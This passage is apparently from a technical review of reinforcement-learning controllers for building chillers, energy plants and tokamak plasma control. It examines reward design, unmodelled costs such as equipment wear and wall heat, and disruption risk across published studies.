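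The paper also concludes that the avoided wear, worth €0.20 in two weeks, more than covers €0.10 of additional electricity. But BOPTEST reports cost per square meter, and the house has 192 m², so the additional electricity cost about €20, a hundred times the avoided wear. It did make the house much more comfortable, with 0.8 K h of discomfort instead of 8.4.

A learner has more to gain from switching chillers on and off in a large plant. *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) simulated a plant with up to seven chillers, a cold-water tank and changing electricity prices. The learner was not penalized for switching. In one week it saved \$556 over rule-based control but switched chillers on or off 114 times, compared with 45 under the rules. MPC saved \$599 with 65 switches, so most of the learner's extra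 switching was probably unnecessary, although the comparison favors MPC because it had perfect forecasts. The first version of MPC also switched extremely often, so the designers added a two-hour averaging step to stop it. The paper's switch counts contradict its statement that the learner cycled the chillers less than the rules did.

### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

Real deployments that measure wear are rare. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one at a research factory in Germany. It is a heating plant, but the wear problem is the same. Two gas engines generate heat and electricity, and their manufacturer specifies that runs should average at least three hours. The reward penalized starts and short runs, and the software also blocked any command that would end a run before three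 hours.

The next table compares switching in these studies. More starts or switches mean more wear, and longer runs mean less.

| Measure | Evidence | Baseline | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| House heat pump, starts per day (SAC) | Simulation | 1.1 | 0 |
| House heat pump, starts per day (PPO) | Simulation | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| District cooling, switches per week | Simulation | 45 | 114 |
| Factory engines, average run in hours | Simulation, 90 days | 15.6 | 4.4 |
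| Factory engines, average run in hours | Real plant, 3 days | 11.2 | 10.8 |

In simulation, the factory's learned controller cut the average run from 15.6 hours to 4.4, much closer to the permitted minimum. One would expect shorter runs when a minimum run time replaces rules that happened to produce long ones. The old rules didn't call for stopping an engine after three hours, while the learned controller had little incentive to keep it running. In the real plant, the average runs were almost equal, but an engine has time for only about six runs of that length in three days, so this isn't good evidence that the problem had gone away.

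The measure also covers only the engines. The learned controller never used the second engine, and it frequently switched the heat-storage tank between charging and discharging. Any wear on the tank's valves and pumps would not appear in the score.

The controller was also cheaper than the rules only in simulation. Heat and power there cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour under the controller and 8.8 under the rules, but in the real plant they cost 8.6 and 8.3 cents. The supply temperature fell short by 3.5 K on average under the controller, compared with 1.1 K under the rules. Lademann and colleagues had calibrated the simulator to within 6 percent of measured electricity and gas use, but this was evidently not accurate enough to predict how the controller would perform in the plant.

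*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) presents a controller for four chillers that cool nine buildings at an Australian university. The controller plans 24 hours ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan, so it could in principle account for a two-hour rule. The paper reports power savings of up to 28 percent over rule-based control. This figure is a maximum, so it isn't comparable with the averages of 9 and 13 percent, and it doesn't show how often the chillers started. No published chiller deployment from 2025 or 2026 seems to report compressor starts alongside its savings.

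### A chiller set to 47°F

In the DeepMind trials, each chiller adjusted its cooling until a sensor for the water leaving it matched the setpoint. The managers' limit of 45°F applied to a different sensor, the master sensor in the supply pipe to the building. The two sensors should read about the same in many circumstances, but at times the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher. A setpoint of 45°F then produced a reading of 43°F at the master sensor. The learned controller therefore set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master sensor's reading to 45°F.

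Luo and colleagues present this as a correction for a miscalibrated sensor. Whether the water met the limit depends on which sensor was wrong.

| Accurate sensor | True temperature at a 45°F setpoint | True temperature at a 47°F setpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 43°F | 45°F | The controller removed 2°F of unnecessary cooling |
| Chiller | 45°F | 47°F | The water was 2°F too warm |
| Neither (each 1°F off) | 44°F | 46°F | The water was 1°F too warm |

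A correction is the more likely explanation. The team's graphs of the two readings show a large jump when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors, so those sensors had drifted. But the learner could not distinguish the two cases. It learned which setpoint makes the master sensor read 45°F, and it would also have chosen 47°F if the master sensor had been faulty, in which case the limit would have been mismeasured.

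An engineer could settle the question with a third, recently calibrated thermometer, or by putting both sensors in an ice bath, where they should read 32°F. Another check is the heat balance, since the heat the chiller passes to the condenser water should roughly equal the heat it takes from the chilled water plus the electricity it uses. If the chilled water normally warms by 10°F in the building, a 2°F error changes the calculated heat by a fifth, which should be noticeable if the flow meters and the other thermometers are accurate. Conditions in the building would also be a hint, because with water at 47°F the air handlers would have to open their valves wider and the air would be more humid.

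The sensor error had kept the water 2°F below the limit, and even a genuine correction removes this accidental margin, which would have absorbed a later fault in the master sensor. The correction can also persist after the error is fixed. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F will suddenly produce water at 47°F. The networks retrain daily, but they might take a while to adapt because each day adds only about 300 readings to the roughly 10,000 from the past month. An alarm that sounds when the two sensors differ by more than 1°F would let people deal with the cause.

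### Comfort, water and starts

Luo and colleagues write that occupants were as comfortable under the learned controller as under the rule-based one, because the learned controller stayed within the managers' limits. Their chart shows the share of time each limit held, and the two controllers did about equally well. They therefore inferred comfort from the plant's readings rather than measuring it in the buildings. The inference is reasonable for temperature, since air handlers that receive cold enough water can usually keep rooms cool. It is weaker for humidity, which depends on how cold the water is, and for any room that was already hard to cool.

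The paper gives no count of complaints, although alternating days would have made it easy to compare the controllers. The comparison would have detected only large differences. With 45 days under each controller and one complaint a day under the rule-based one, complaints would have had to rise by about 70 percent for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

It doesn't report water use either. The controller saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder, but this probably changed water use little, because evaporation depends mainly on how much heat the towers remove. If colder condenser water reduces a chiller's power from 0.6 to 0.5 kW per ton of cooling, for example, the tower has to remove 4.0 kW per ton instead of 4.1, or about 2 percent less. A meter on the tower's supply pipe would have confirmed that the change was small.

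Wear is the most important gap. The tower fans presumably worked harder, and colder condenser water also reduces the difference in refrigerant pressure across the chiller. Trane requires at least 3 pounds per square inch for its centrifugal models and warns of operating problems below that. One of the 83 constraints may have covered this, but the paper doesn't list them all. It also doesn't give each chiller's number of starts or running hours. Daily alternation would allow a fair comparison of starts but not of breakdowns, because both controllers wear out the same compressors.

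## Reward terms and coil limits in controllers of plasma shape

Luo and colleagues gave their chiller controller one quantity to minimize and 83 limits to respect. Designers of learned tokamak controllers have instead put many targets into the reward and taught most of the limits in simulation, by ending a run whenever the controller breaks one. The reward therefore covers much more of what the physicists want, but limits taught this way protect the machine only as well as the controller has learned them.

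### Current, boundary and X-points

The plasma current flows the long way around the ring and produces part of the magnetic field that confines the plasma. The plasma's boundary is the outermost surface on which field lines close on themselves instead of running into the wall. In cross-section, the boundary is a contour line of magnetic flux, like a height contour on a map. Elongation is the plasma's height divided by its width, and triangularity measures how far the plasma's top leans toward the center of the ring.

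Some plasmas rest against the wall. In others, called diverted plasmas, the coils create an X-point, where the boundary contour crosses itself. Particles that leak out follow two "legs" to a part of the wall built to take the heat.

Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists 18 components from which the TCV team built its rewards:

| Subject | Components |
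|---|---|
| Current and position | Plasma current; radial and vertical position |
| Boundary | Distance from target points; flux at target points; half-width; elongation; triangularity; point of contact with the wall or X-point |
| X-points | Whether the plasma is diverted; number of X-points; distance from their targets; flux at the targets; flux gradient at the targets; flux along the legs; distance of unrequested X-points from the boundary |
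| Coils | Currents in two groups of shaping coils; difference between the currents in the two ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current; voltage requests outside the limits |

Each experiment used a selection of reward terms. Felici reports that the team needed some trial and error but eventually found one reward function that worked for most cases.

### From centimeters to a score

At every training step, the simulator supplies the exact plasma state, and software compares it with the targets. Degrave and colleagues convert each error into a score between 0 and 1. For the boundary, they first merge the distances for its 32 target points into one number.

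Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, spell out one of the conversions. For an error $e$, it amounts to

$$s(e) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(e-g)/(b-g)}}\right)$$

The designer chooses a "good" error $g$, which earns the full score of 1, and a "bad" error $b$, which earns 0.1. The original boundary term used $g = 0.5$ cm and $b = 5$ cm. Tracey and colleagues also tried a stricter version with $g = 0$ and $b = 2.5$ cm.

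| Error | Score, original term | Score, stricter term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.57 cm | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

Under the original term, a controller already within half a centimeter of its target earns no extra reward for reducing the error further. The stricter term does reward this, but it barely changes at large errors. Reducing the error from 10 to 9 cm raises the original score by about 0.004 and the stricter one by about a hundredth as much, so under the stricter term a controller that starts far from its target gets little indication of which way to move.

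### A total that follows the worst score

The scores then have to become a single number. Degrave and colleagues used either a weighted geometric mean or a function called SmoothMax:

$$\text{SmoothMax} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

The $x_i$ are the scores, the $w_i$ are their weights, and $\alpha$ sets how much the worst score counts. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the ordinary weighted average. Despite the name, designers use negative values of $\alpha$, which move the result toward the lowest score.

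Suppose the plasma current scores 0.9 and the boundary scores 0.3, with equal weights. At $\alpha = -1$, the exponential factors are 0.407 and 0.741, and the total is $(0.9 \times 0.407 + 0.3 \times 0.741)/1.147 = 0.51$. At $\alpha = -5$, the factors are 0.011 and 0.223, and the total is 0.33, barely above the worse score. The geometric mean is 0.52.

| $\alpha$ | Scores 0.9 and 0.3 | Worse score rises to 0.4 | Better score rises to 1.0 |
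|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

In the last entry, where $\alpha = -5$, perfecting the plasma current lowers the total because the better score's already small weight in the average shrinks further. Differentiating the formula shows that, for negative $\alpha$, raising a score lowers the total whenever that score exceeds the total by more than $1/|\alpha|$, here 0.2. Tracey and colleagues warn that a strongly negative $\alpha$ removes the incentive to improve anything except the worst component. It can even slightly reverse the incentive to improve the other components, at least until the worst one catches up. The geometric mean doesn't have this problem, but a single score of zero makes the total zero.

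Degrave and colleagues scaled the reward so that a perfect second of control earns 100 points. The controller issues 10,000 commands a second, so each step earns at most 0.01 points.

### Coil limits and terminations

Degrave and colleagues used terminations, which end a simulated run early, to enforce operating limits, including those on maximum coil current and the edge safety factor. The edge safety factor is the number of times a field line near the boundary circles the ring the long way for each turn the short way, and a plasma becomes unstable if the factor falls too low. Felici says a run can also end because the plasma strays too far from its target or the simulator's equations fail to converge. The simulator checked the termination conditions five times per command, so a brief violation between two commands also counted.

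Each termination also brought a large negative reward. Without it, the controller would lose only the rewards it could have earned in the rest of the run. With at most 0.01 points per step and a discount factor of 0.99, those discounted rewards total at most $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$ point. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from the negative reward.

The discount factor also limits how early the controller responds to a coil's approaching current limit. Software can enforce a voltage limit, which is an action constraint, by clipping the command, but a current limit is an observation constraint because current builds up over many steps. Suppose a coil with an inductance of 10 millihenries and negligible resistance receives a permitted 100 volts. Its current rises by 10,000 amperes per second and reaches a limit of 1,000 amperes after 0.1 seconds, although every command was allowed. When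 the current starts to rise, the penalty is 1,000 steps away and is discounted to 0.004 percent of its value. It becomes substantial only in the last 10 milliseconds or so, when the controller may need the same coil to hold the plasma in place.

Degrave and colleagues report that their controllers learned to stay within the limits. But the reward and termination conditions are not evaluated while the network runs on the tokamak. The limits on current were soft penalties in training, and the team warns that training this way doesn't guarantee that the plasma will avoid a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement.

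Tracey and colleagues cut training from about 40 hours to 10 by splitting one long simulated experiment into three shorter pieces, each with its own starting state. The split created another risk. Coil currents reset at the start of each piece, so a controller could learn to ramp them up too far without training on the later effects. To guard against this, the team also trained some copies on the full experiment. They saw no sign of the problem in simulation or in a test on TCV.

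### Behavior that the reward left open

When Degrave and colleagues rewarded the controller only for reaching a given position and plasma current, it made the plasma almost round. A round plasma is the easiest to hold, but it does not keep heat as well as some other shapes, and the reward had no term for keeping heat. This is a clear example, from a real machine, of a controller performing worse on something its reward left out. It did no harm, because anyone who wants a stretched plasma can add that shape to the reward.

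Conventional controllers usually reserve the ohmic coils for driving the plasma current and use other coils for shaping. The learned controller mixed the two roles and sometimes ran very different currents in the two ohmic coils, while other coils compensated. This did not harm the plasma, but the imbalance put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The team then added the reward term that keeps the two currents close together.

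Another term dealt with a fault in the power supplies. When a coil's current changed direction and the controller requested too little voltage, the supply could stay stuck at zero current for some time. The team found this hard to model, so they penalized currents near zero. The controller learned to request a high voltage so that the current crossed zero quickly. A further term discouraged X-points in the empty space outside the plasma.

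The chiller trials mostly revealed rules that were too strict, whereas on TCV people noticed unwanted behavior and added terms to prevent it. This suggests that the team's advice to specify as little as possible works best when someone examines each result. The advice did work in an experiment with two plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel at once. The reward specified their positions and increasing currents but not their shapes, and the controller maintained both droplets for the full 200 milliseconds.

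### Stricter terms in simulation and on TCV

Degrave and colleagues tested a controller trained with the original reward while changing the plasma's current, shape and position. They aimed for errors below 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm, and the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm. Tracey and colleagues wanted to know how much further changing the reward could reduce the errors.

The first and simplest task was to hold a plasma in the shape it already had. In simulation, the stricter boundary term cut the average error across five training runs from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. A version that started loose and gradually tightened reached 0.49 cm, which was no clear improvement. The team attributes this to the critic having to keep relearning the value of each state as the reward changed.

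The second task was to form a "snowflake", in which two X-points sit close together so that the plasma's exhaust reaches the wall in more places. The controller had to create the X-points and then move them closer together.

| Training for the snowflake (simulation) | X-point error (cm) | Boundary error (cm) | Current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.8% |
| Original reward, trained longer | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
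| Original reward, then stricter X-point term | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.7% |
| Stricter X-point term from the start | 1.20 | 4.54 | 6.1% |

Adding the stricter term after the first phase of training cut the X-point error by 57 percent. Some of that reduction came from the extra training. Compared with the controller that only trained longer, the error was 47 percent lower. The boundary and current were slightly less accurate than with longer training alone, but those differences were not statistically significant.

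Training with an equally strict reward from the start usually failed, and the controllers struggled to create the second X-point. That fits a score that barely changes when errors are large. SmoothMax probably made the problem worse, because when the X-point score is near zero, the combined reward barely rises as the other scores improve.

Results for the boundary term were less encouraging in tests on TCV. Each figure in the last column comes from a single experiment, or "shot".

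| Controller holding a fixed shape | Boundary error, simulation (cm) | Boundary error, TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Updated training, original term | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Updated training, stricter term | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The stricter reward term halved the error in simulation but gave a slightly larger error on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the stricter controller handled this less well. The difference may also be meaningless, because it is only 0.16 cm between two single shots, and the method that reconstructs the boundary from magnetic measurements is typically accurate to about 1 cm.

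The stricter snowflake controller had an X-point error of 1.74 cm on TCV, compared with 3.66 cm for its predecessor in an earlier shot. It brought the two X-points to within 6.7 cm of each other, but then the plasma began to oscillate vertically, the boundary switched back and forth between the X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the controller took over. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before the controller lost control. One shot can't establish that pursuing accuracy caused the disruption, but a tracking error measured over the successful part of a shot doesn't show how close the plasma is to instability.

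### A boundary that moved toward the wall

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their controller sent commands to 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second. The reward had only three terms: the average distance between the boundary and its target, and the distances of the plasma's magnetic center and the X-point from their targets. They used the same scoring curve as Tracey and colleagues, with a good error of 0 and a bad error of 8 cm, and combined the scores with SmoothMax at $\alpha = -5$. A simulated run ended if the plasma strayed more than 16 cm from its target.

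In shot 201382, the controller ran for three seconds, longer than any run in its training. It kept the center of the plasma in place, even after the operators switched off a separate fast loop for vertical stability. But the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this expansion to extra heating, which raised the plasma's pressure above that of the reference case, and to the controller producing about 15 percent less total current in the shaping coils.

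The training explains this behavior better than the reward does. The reward had a term for the boundary but none for coil current, so the controller gained no reward by saving current at the expense of the wall. The simulated plasmas used in training had no external heating and cooled during each run, so the controller had little experience of a plasma that stayed hot. A second generation of controllers, trained on plasmas with constant temperature and density profiles, kept the boundary within about 1.5 cm of its target and the center within 1 cm, and changes in heating no longer had a visible effect on the center. The paper describes the same reward for both generations.

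The reward still did little to prevent this kind of drift because it averaged the distance over the whole boundary. A plasma that is 4 cm out of place along a quarter of its boundary and correctly placed elsewhere has an average error of 1 cm and scores 0.82. A uniform error of 1 cm gets the same score, although it leaves much more room at the wall. A term for the smallest gap between plasma and wall would distinguish the two cases, much as a limit on the hottest rack does in a server hall.

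Even a well-chosen reward term can't correct an error that the simulator doesn't show. The second-generation controllers typically placed the X-point within 0.4 cm of its target horizontally, but Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues report vertical errors of up to 4 cm in *Advanced magnetic plasma control enabled by reinforcement learning*. An error that large would score only 0.37 and dominate the total at $\alpha = -5$, so the reward strongly favored removing it in simulation. The X-point's height depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training didn't control.

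### Idle shaping coils on EXL-50U

Two papers from August 2026 describe learned controllers on EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak in China. Spherical tokamaks have a very narrow central hole, so the plasma looks more like a cored apple than a ring. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded only plasma current, radial position and vertical position, and took the plain average of the three scores. An average penalizes a single low score less than SmoothMax with $\alpha = -5$ does. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0 average 0.63, whereas SmoothMax would give 0.02.

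The controller held the plasma for 650 milliseconds, while a separate PID loop handled fast vertical control. Compared with a similar shot under PID control, the average radial error fell from 1.6 to 0.5 cm, but the largest error in plasma current rose from 19 to 32 kiloamperes.

The current in two pairs of shaping coils dropped to nearly zero, which Guo and colleagues explain by the absence of any reward for shape. The controller also used one pair of positioning coils more and another pair less. The researchers call this an efficient strategy but warn that it may leave less margin against vertical instability in more demanding plasmas. This warning is an inference, since the experiments didn't measure the loss of margin.

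The reward did not penalize commands. The software mapped the network's output onto each power supply's voltage range, so the voltage limits held automatically, but the policy had no explicit limit on coil current. Guo and colleagues conclude that the machine needs a backup PID controller and an interlock for protection.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used an even simpler reward for the fast vertical loop. If $Z_t$ is the plasma's height above the midplane at step $t$, the reward is the reduction in its distance from the midplane:

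$$r_t = |Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$$

A simulated run ended at a displacement of 5 cm. Without discounting, these rewards add up to $|Z_0| - |Z_T|$ because the intermediate terms cancel. A plasma that moves up and down for the whole run but ends at the midplane would score the same as one that barely moves. A discount factor below 1 fixes this, since the sum then includes a small deduction for the displacement at every step. The paper doesn't give its discount factor.

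No reward term covers the voltage on the vertical-control coils, yet the learned controller used less of it than PID. In one simulated test, its typical voltage was 24 volts, against 36 for PID, though it tracked the target less closely. On the real machine, it used less voltage in all seven shots examined, and both controllers typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm. PID always ran for the 100 milliseconds just before the learned controller took over, so a steady change in the plasma could explain part of the difference. Still, these measurements are evidence that a controller can use less voltage without being rewarded for it. In one shot, tracking became visibly worse once the plasma current began to ramp down, a phase the learned controller couldn't adapt to.

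### Wall heat and coil fatigue

Some important costs had no term of their own on any of these machines.

| Quantity | TCV | DIII-D | EXL-50U (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma boundary | Reward terms | Reward term | None |
| Coil current | Reward terms and termination | None | None |
| Force on the structure | Indirectly, through the ohmic-coil term | None | None |
| Heat load on the wall | None | None | None |
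| Coil fatigue | None | None | None |

The shape terms protect the wall to some extent, because the boundary and the legs determine where the heat arrives, but not how concentrated it is. The same power does less harm if the field lines spread apart before they reach the wall, an effect called flux expansion. Doubling the area that receives the heat halves the heat per square meter. Degrave and colleagues suggest flux expansion as a future target. It would be practical because their simulator already calculates the magnetic field. A direct heat-load term would need a simulator that also models how heat moves through the plasma.

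Coil fatigue depends on how often the forces on a coil rise and fall, and by how much. Suppose the force grows with the square of the current and the number of cycles a coil survives falls with the fourth power of the force. Current peaks that are 10 percent higher would then cut the coil's life by more than half. A limit on maximum current wouldn't prevent this, because the higher peaks can still be below it. The penalty for near-zero currents on TCV might add to the fatigue by encouraging bursts of high voltage, though the team doesn't report any such effect.

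The evidence suggests that learned controllers are often gentler on the coils. Total shaping-coil current was lower in the DIII-D shot, and the vertical-control coils on EXL-50U needed less voltage. The voltage on its central solenoid also stayed nearly constant under the controller of Guo and colleagues, whereas PID had made large, rapid adjustments. But none of these papers reports load-cycle counts or strain measurements. On TCV, the controller already reads the current in all 19 coils 10,000 times a second, so if those readings are stored, a researcher could count the cycles under learned and conventional control without running another experiment.

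## Plasma performance against the risk of disruption

Coil fatigue builds up over many shots, but a disruption can damage a tokamak within milliseconds. When the plasma loses confinement, its heat reaches the wall almost immediately, and then its current collapses. The collapse induces currents in the vessel, and the magnetic field pushes hard on them. The collapse can also accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light, and a beam of these can melt part of the wall. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER's plasma-facing components.

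A controller could avoid most disruptions by keeping the plasma's pressure low. But fusion power rises roughly with the square of the pressure, so physicists want the highest pressure the plasma can sustain without disrupting.

### Pressure and tearing

Beta ($\beta$) is the plasma's pressure as a percentage of the magnetic field's pressure. Physicists compare plasmas by normalized beta:

$$\beta_N = \beta\,\frac{a B}{I}$$

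Here $a$ is half the plasma's width in meters, $B$ is the magnetic field in teslas and $I$ is the plasma current in millions of amperes. On DIII-D, where $a$ is 0.67 m, a field of 2 teslas and a current of 1.34 million amperes make the fraction equal to 1. A $\beta_N$ of 2.3 then means the plasma's pressure is 2.3 percent of the magnetic field's pressure.

High pressure makes a tearing instability more likely. At certain depths in the plasma, a magnetic field line closes on itself after a few turns, for example two the long way around the ring and one the short way. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, field lines there can break and reconnect into separate loops called magnetic islands. Heat crosses an island easily, which flattens the pressure. In a high-pressure plasma, part of the current comes from the pressure gradient, so flattening the pressure removes some of that current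 and makes the island grow. In one DIII-D shot, tearing began at 3.25 seconds, the island stopped rotating and locked to the wall at 3.4, and the plasma disrupted at 3.8.

### A score for the risk of tearing

Seo, Conlin and colleagues, in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*, trained a neural network to predict $\beta_N$ and a tearing score from 0 to 1, which they call tearability, 25 milliseconds ahead. The inputs are five measured profiles, such as temperature and density from the center to the edge, and the proposed settings for heating and plasma shape. The data came from 8,505 DIII-D shots. The best version gives a randomly chosen unstable moment a higher score than a randomly chosen stable one about 91 percent of the time.

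The score overstates the probability of instability because unstable moments are rare, and the team repeated them in the training data until they were as common as stable ones. If 5 percent of real moments were unstable, for example, scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 would correspond to probabilities of about 1, 5 and 11 percent.

Even an accurate score can't show exactly when tearing will start, because an island usually needs a magnetic disturbance to set it off. In one shot the score was close to 1 for more than a second before tearing began, a delay that gives a controller time to act. In another shot, reducing the heating power from 7 to 3 MW brought the score back to zero, and the plasma stayed stable for more than a second, though it tore later.

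### A reward with a cliff

The team then used this network as a simulator to train a controller with the following reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T$ is the predicted tearability, and $k$ is a threshold the designer chooses. The next table shows the reward for three invented plasma states at the thresholds the team tried.

| State | $\beta_N$ | $T$ | Reward, $k=0.2$ | Reward, $k=0.5$ | Reward, $k=0.7$ |
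|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.7 | 0.05 | **1.70** | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Just below 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.45 | −0.25 | **2.20** | 2.20 |
| Just above 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.55 | −0.35 | −0.05 | **2.30** |

At $k=0.5$, moving from the second state to the third raises $\beta_N$ by 0.1 but lowers the reward by 2.25. The penalty is formally soft, but this sharp drop makes it act almost like a hard constraint. Below the threshold, the reward does not depend on risk, so the second state scores higher than the cautious one. The reward therefore favors running just under the limit and gives no credit for keeping a margin.

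The controller adjusted the total power of the neutral beams (fast atoms that heat the plasma) and the triangularity of the plasma's top. Existing control loops converted its outputs into coil currents and settings for eight individual beams. The team kept the edge safety factor near 3 and the beams' torque at or below 1 newton-meter to imitate ITER's planned baseline plasma, which is particularly prone to tearing.

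### The DIII-D shots

| Shot | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, $\beta_N$ target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Learned, $k=0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 s, disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, $k=0.5$ | Stable to the planned end |
| 193281 | Learned, $k=0.7$ | Stable to the planned end, $T$ near 0.7 after 3.5 s |
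| 193282 | Learned, with 1.8 MW of radio-frequency heating | Disruption after an unrelated loss of current control |

With $k=0.5$, the controller achieved more pressure over the whole shot than the stable reference did, and the estimated tearability stayed just below 0.5, as the reward encourages.

The plasma disrupted under the most cautious controller, which used a threshold of $k=0.2$. Operators had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state, but the controller was trained without that limit and often cut the power to the minimum. When the network signaled the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the controller couldn't reduce the power any further. Seo and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs an optimal value, but one shot per threshold is too little evidence to establish that. Training the cautious controller with the real power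 limits might have been enough to fix the problem.

Over the whole session, all but one of the shots before the learned controller took over disrupted, and only two did afterwards. This is encouraging, but the comparison makes the learned controller look better than it should, because the "before" group includes shots in which tearing started before the controller was due to take over.

### How far to trust the limit

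The reward limits tearability, the network's estimate of the risk of tearing, so the controller's safety depends on how accurate the network is in the states the controller steers toward. Because the controller is optimized for high pressure and low tearability, it will favor any state whose risk the network underestimates. Low tearability during a shot is also weak evidence of safety, because the same network calculated it. The magnetic sensors' record of whether tearing occurred is better evidence.

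The training also covers only the next 25 milliseconds. Each example starts from a recorded plasma, and the network predicts the next pressure and score but not the next profiles. The controller therefore has little opportunity to learn that a move will leave it without options half a second later. This is an inference from the described training, but it would help explain why tearability stayed high with $k=0.7$ and why the $k=0.2$ controller ran out of options.

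Seo and colleagues address several of these concerns. They found that 10 percent errors in measured temperature and density changed the score by an average of about 10 and 20 percent, respectively, without changing its trend. However, a 20 percent change could move a score from 0.45 to 0.54, across the threshold. They also checked that the inputs during the experiments lay within the range of the training data, but inputs that are each within range can still form a combination unlike any in that data. They respond to the objection that there were few shots by saying that each one contains many control cycles. Those cycles test how the controller responds, but each shot provides only one observation of whether the plasma disrupts.

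The team counts shot 193282 as evidence of robustness, because the controller brought tearability back down after the plasma current fluctuated. But the plasma later disrupted because it had too little current. The reward has no term for low current, the density limit, or vertical instability. The team describes the work as an early proof of concept and notes that other plasma scenarios would need different rewards.

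The paper's best argument for a learned controller is that lowering the pressure can make tearing more likely, so a rule that always cuts power can backfire. Its experiments also ran at a lower edge safety factor than those with an earlier controller that adjusted only beam power. Lowering this factor from 4 to 3 raises the paper's measure of fusion gain by 78 percent at the same $\beta_N$.

### Microwave beams aimed before the tear

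A follow-up on DIII-D kept a learned predictor but replaced the learned controller with simple rules. In *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, the controller divides microwave heating between two jobs. Normally the microwaves drive the off-center current that this high-performance plasma needs. When the predicted risk rises, the controller aims some of them at the place where tearing would start, to replace the current that an island would remove. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, by Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which one microwave source switches jobs at a 10 percent probability of tearing, a second at 20 percent, and so on. Suppressing tearing all the time would use more heating power than necessary, according to *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on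 DIII-D*.

*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the predictor was right in 9 of 11 shots on a real machine. In both failures, a different magnetic disturbance triggered the tearing. The network couldn't detect that disturbance from its inputs, so its estimate left out the risk.

They also report that active control avoided tearing in three shots under previously unstable conditions. However, *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) identifies a very late tearing mode in one of the three, shot 199606, with little loss of pressure. It finds none in shot 199607, but *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) reports renewed tearing activity there at 3.4 seconds. The control probably delayed or weakened the instability, but "avoided" may be too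 strong.

A more recent controller, described in Rothstein's *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (2026), redirects the remaining microwave sources when one fails during a shot. Benchmarks still concentrate on performance. In the four tasks of *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026), a learner must follow targets for rotation, density, temperature or pressure, so a high score doesn't show that a controller avoids disruptions.

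### Ending a shot safely

When a plasma is close to disrupting, operators have to reduce its current and energy gradually rather than switch it off, and this ramp-down can itself cause a disruption. The highest density at which a plasma usually remains stable, the Greenwald limit, is proportional to its current, so halving the current without removing particles doubles the density relative to the limit. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* that most disruptions in a recent high-performance campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, happened during ramp-down. Raising the current at JET from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20 to 50 percent.

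They trained a model on 311 TCV ramp-downs, only five of them from high-performance plasmas, and used reinforcement learning to plan the current, shape and beam power over time. Operators then programmed the plan into TCV, so the learner made no decisions during the shot. At each step, the reward subtracts 5 for time, plus amounts proportional to the remaining energy and current. It also subtracts penalties weighted 1,000 for soft limits and 50,000 for "hard" ones:

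| Quantity | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Density, as a share of the Greenwald limit | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Edge safety factor | At least 3.2 | At least 2 |
| Growth rate of vertical instability | 750 per second | None |
| Pressure relative to the plasma current's own field | 1.75 | None |

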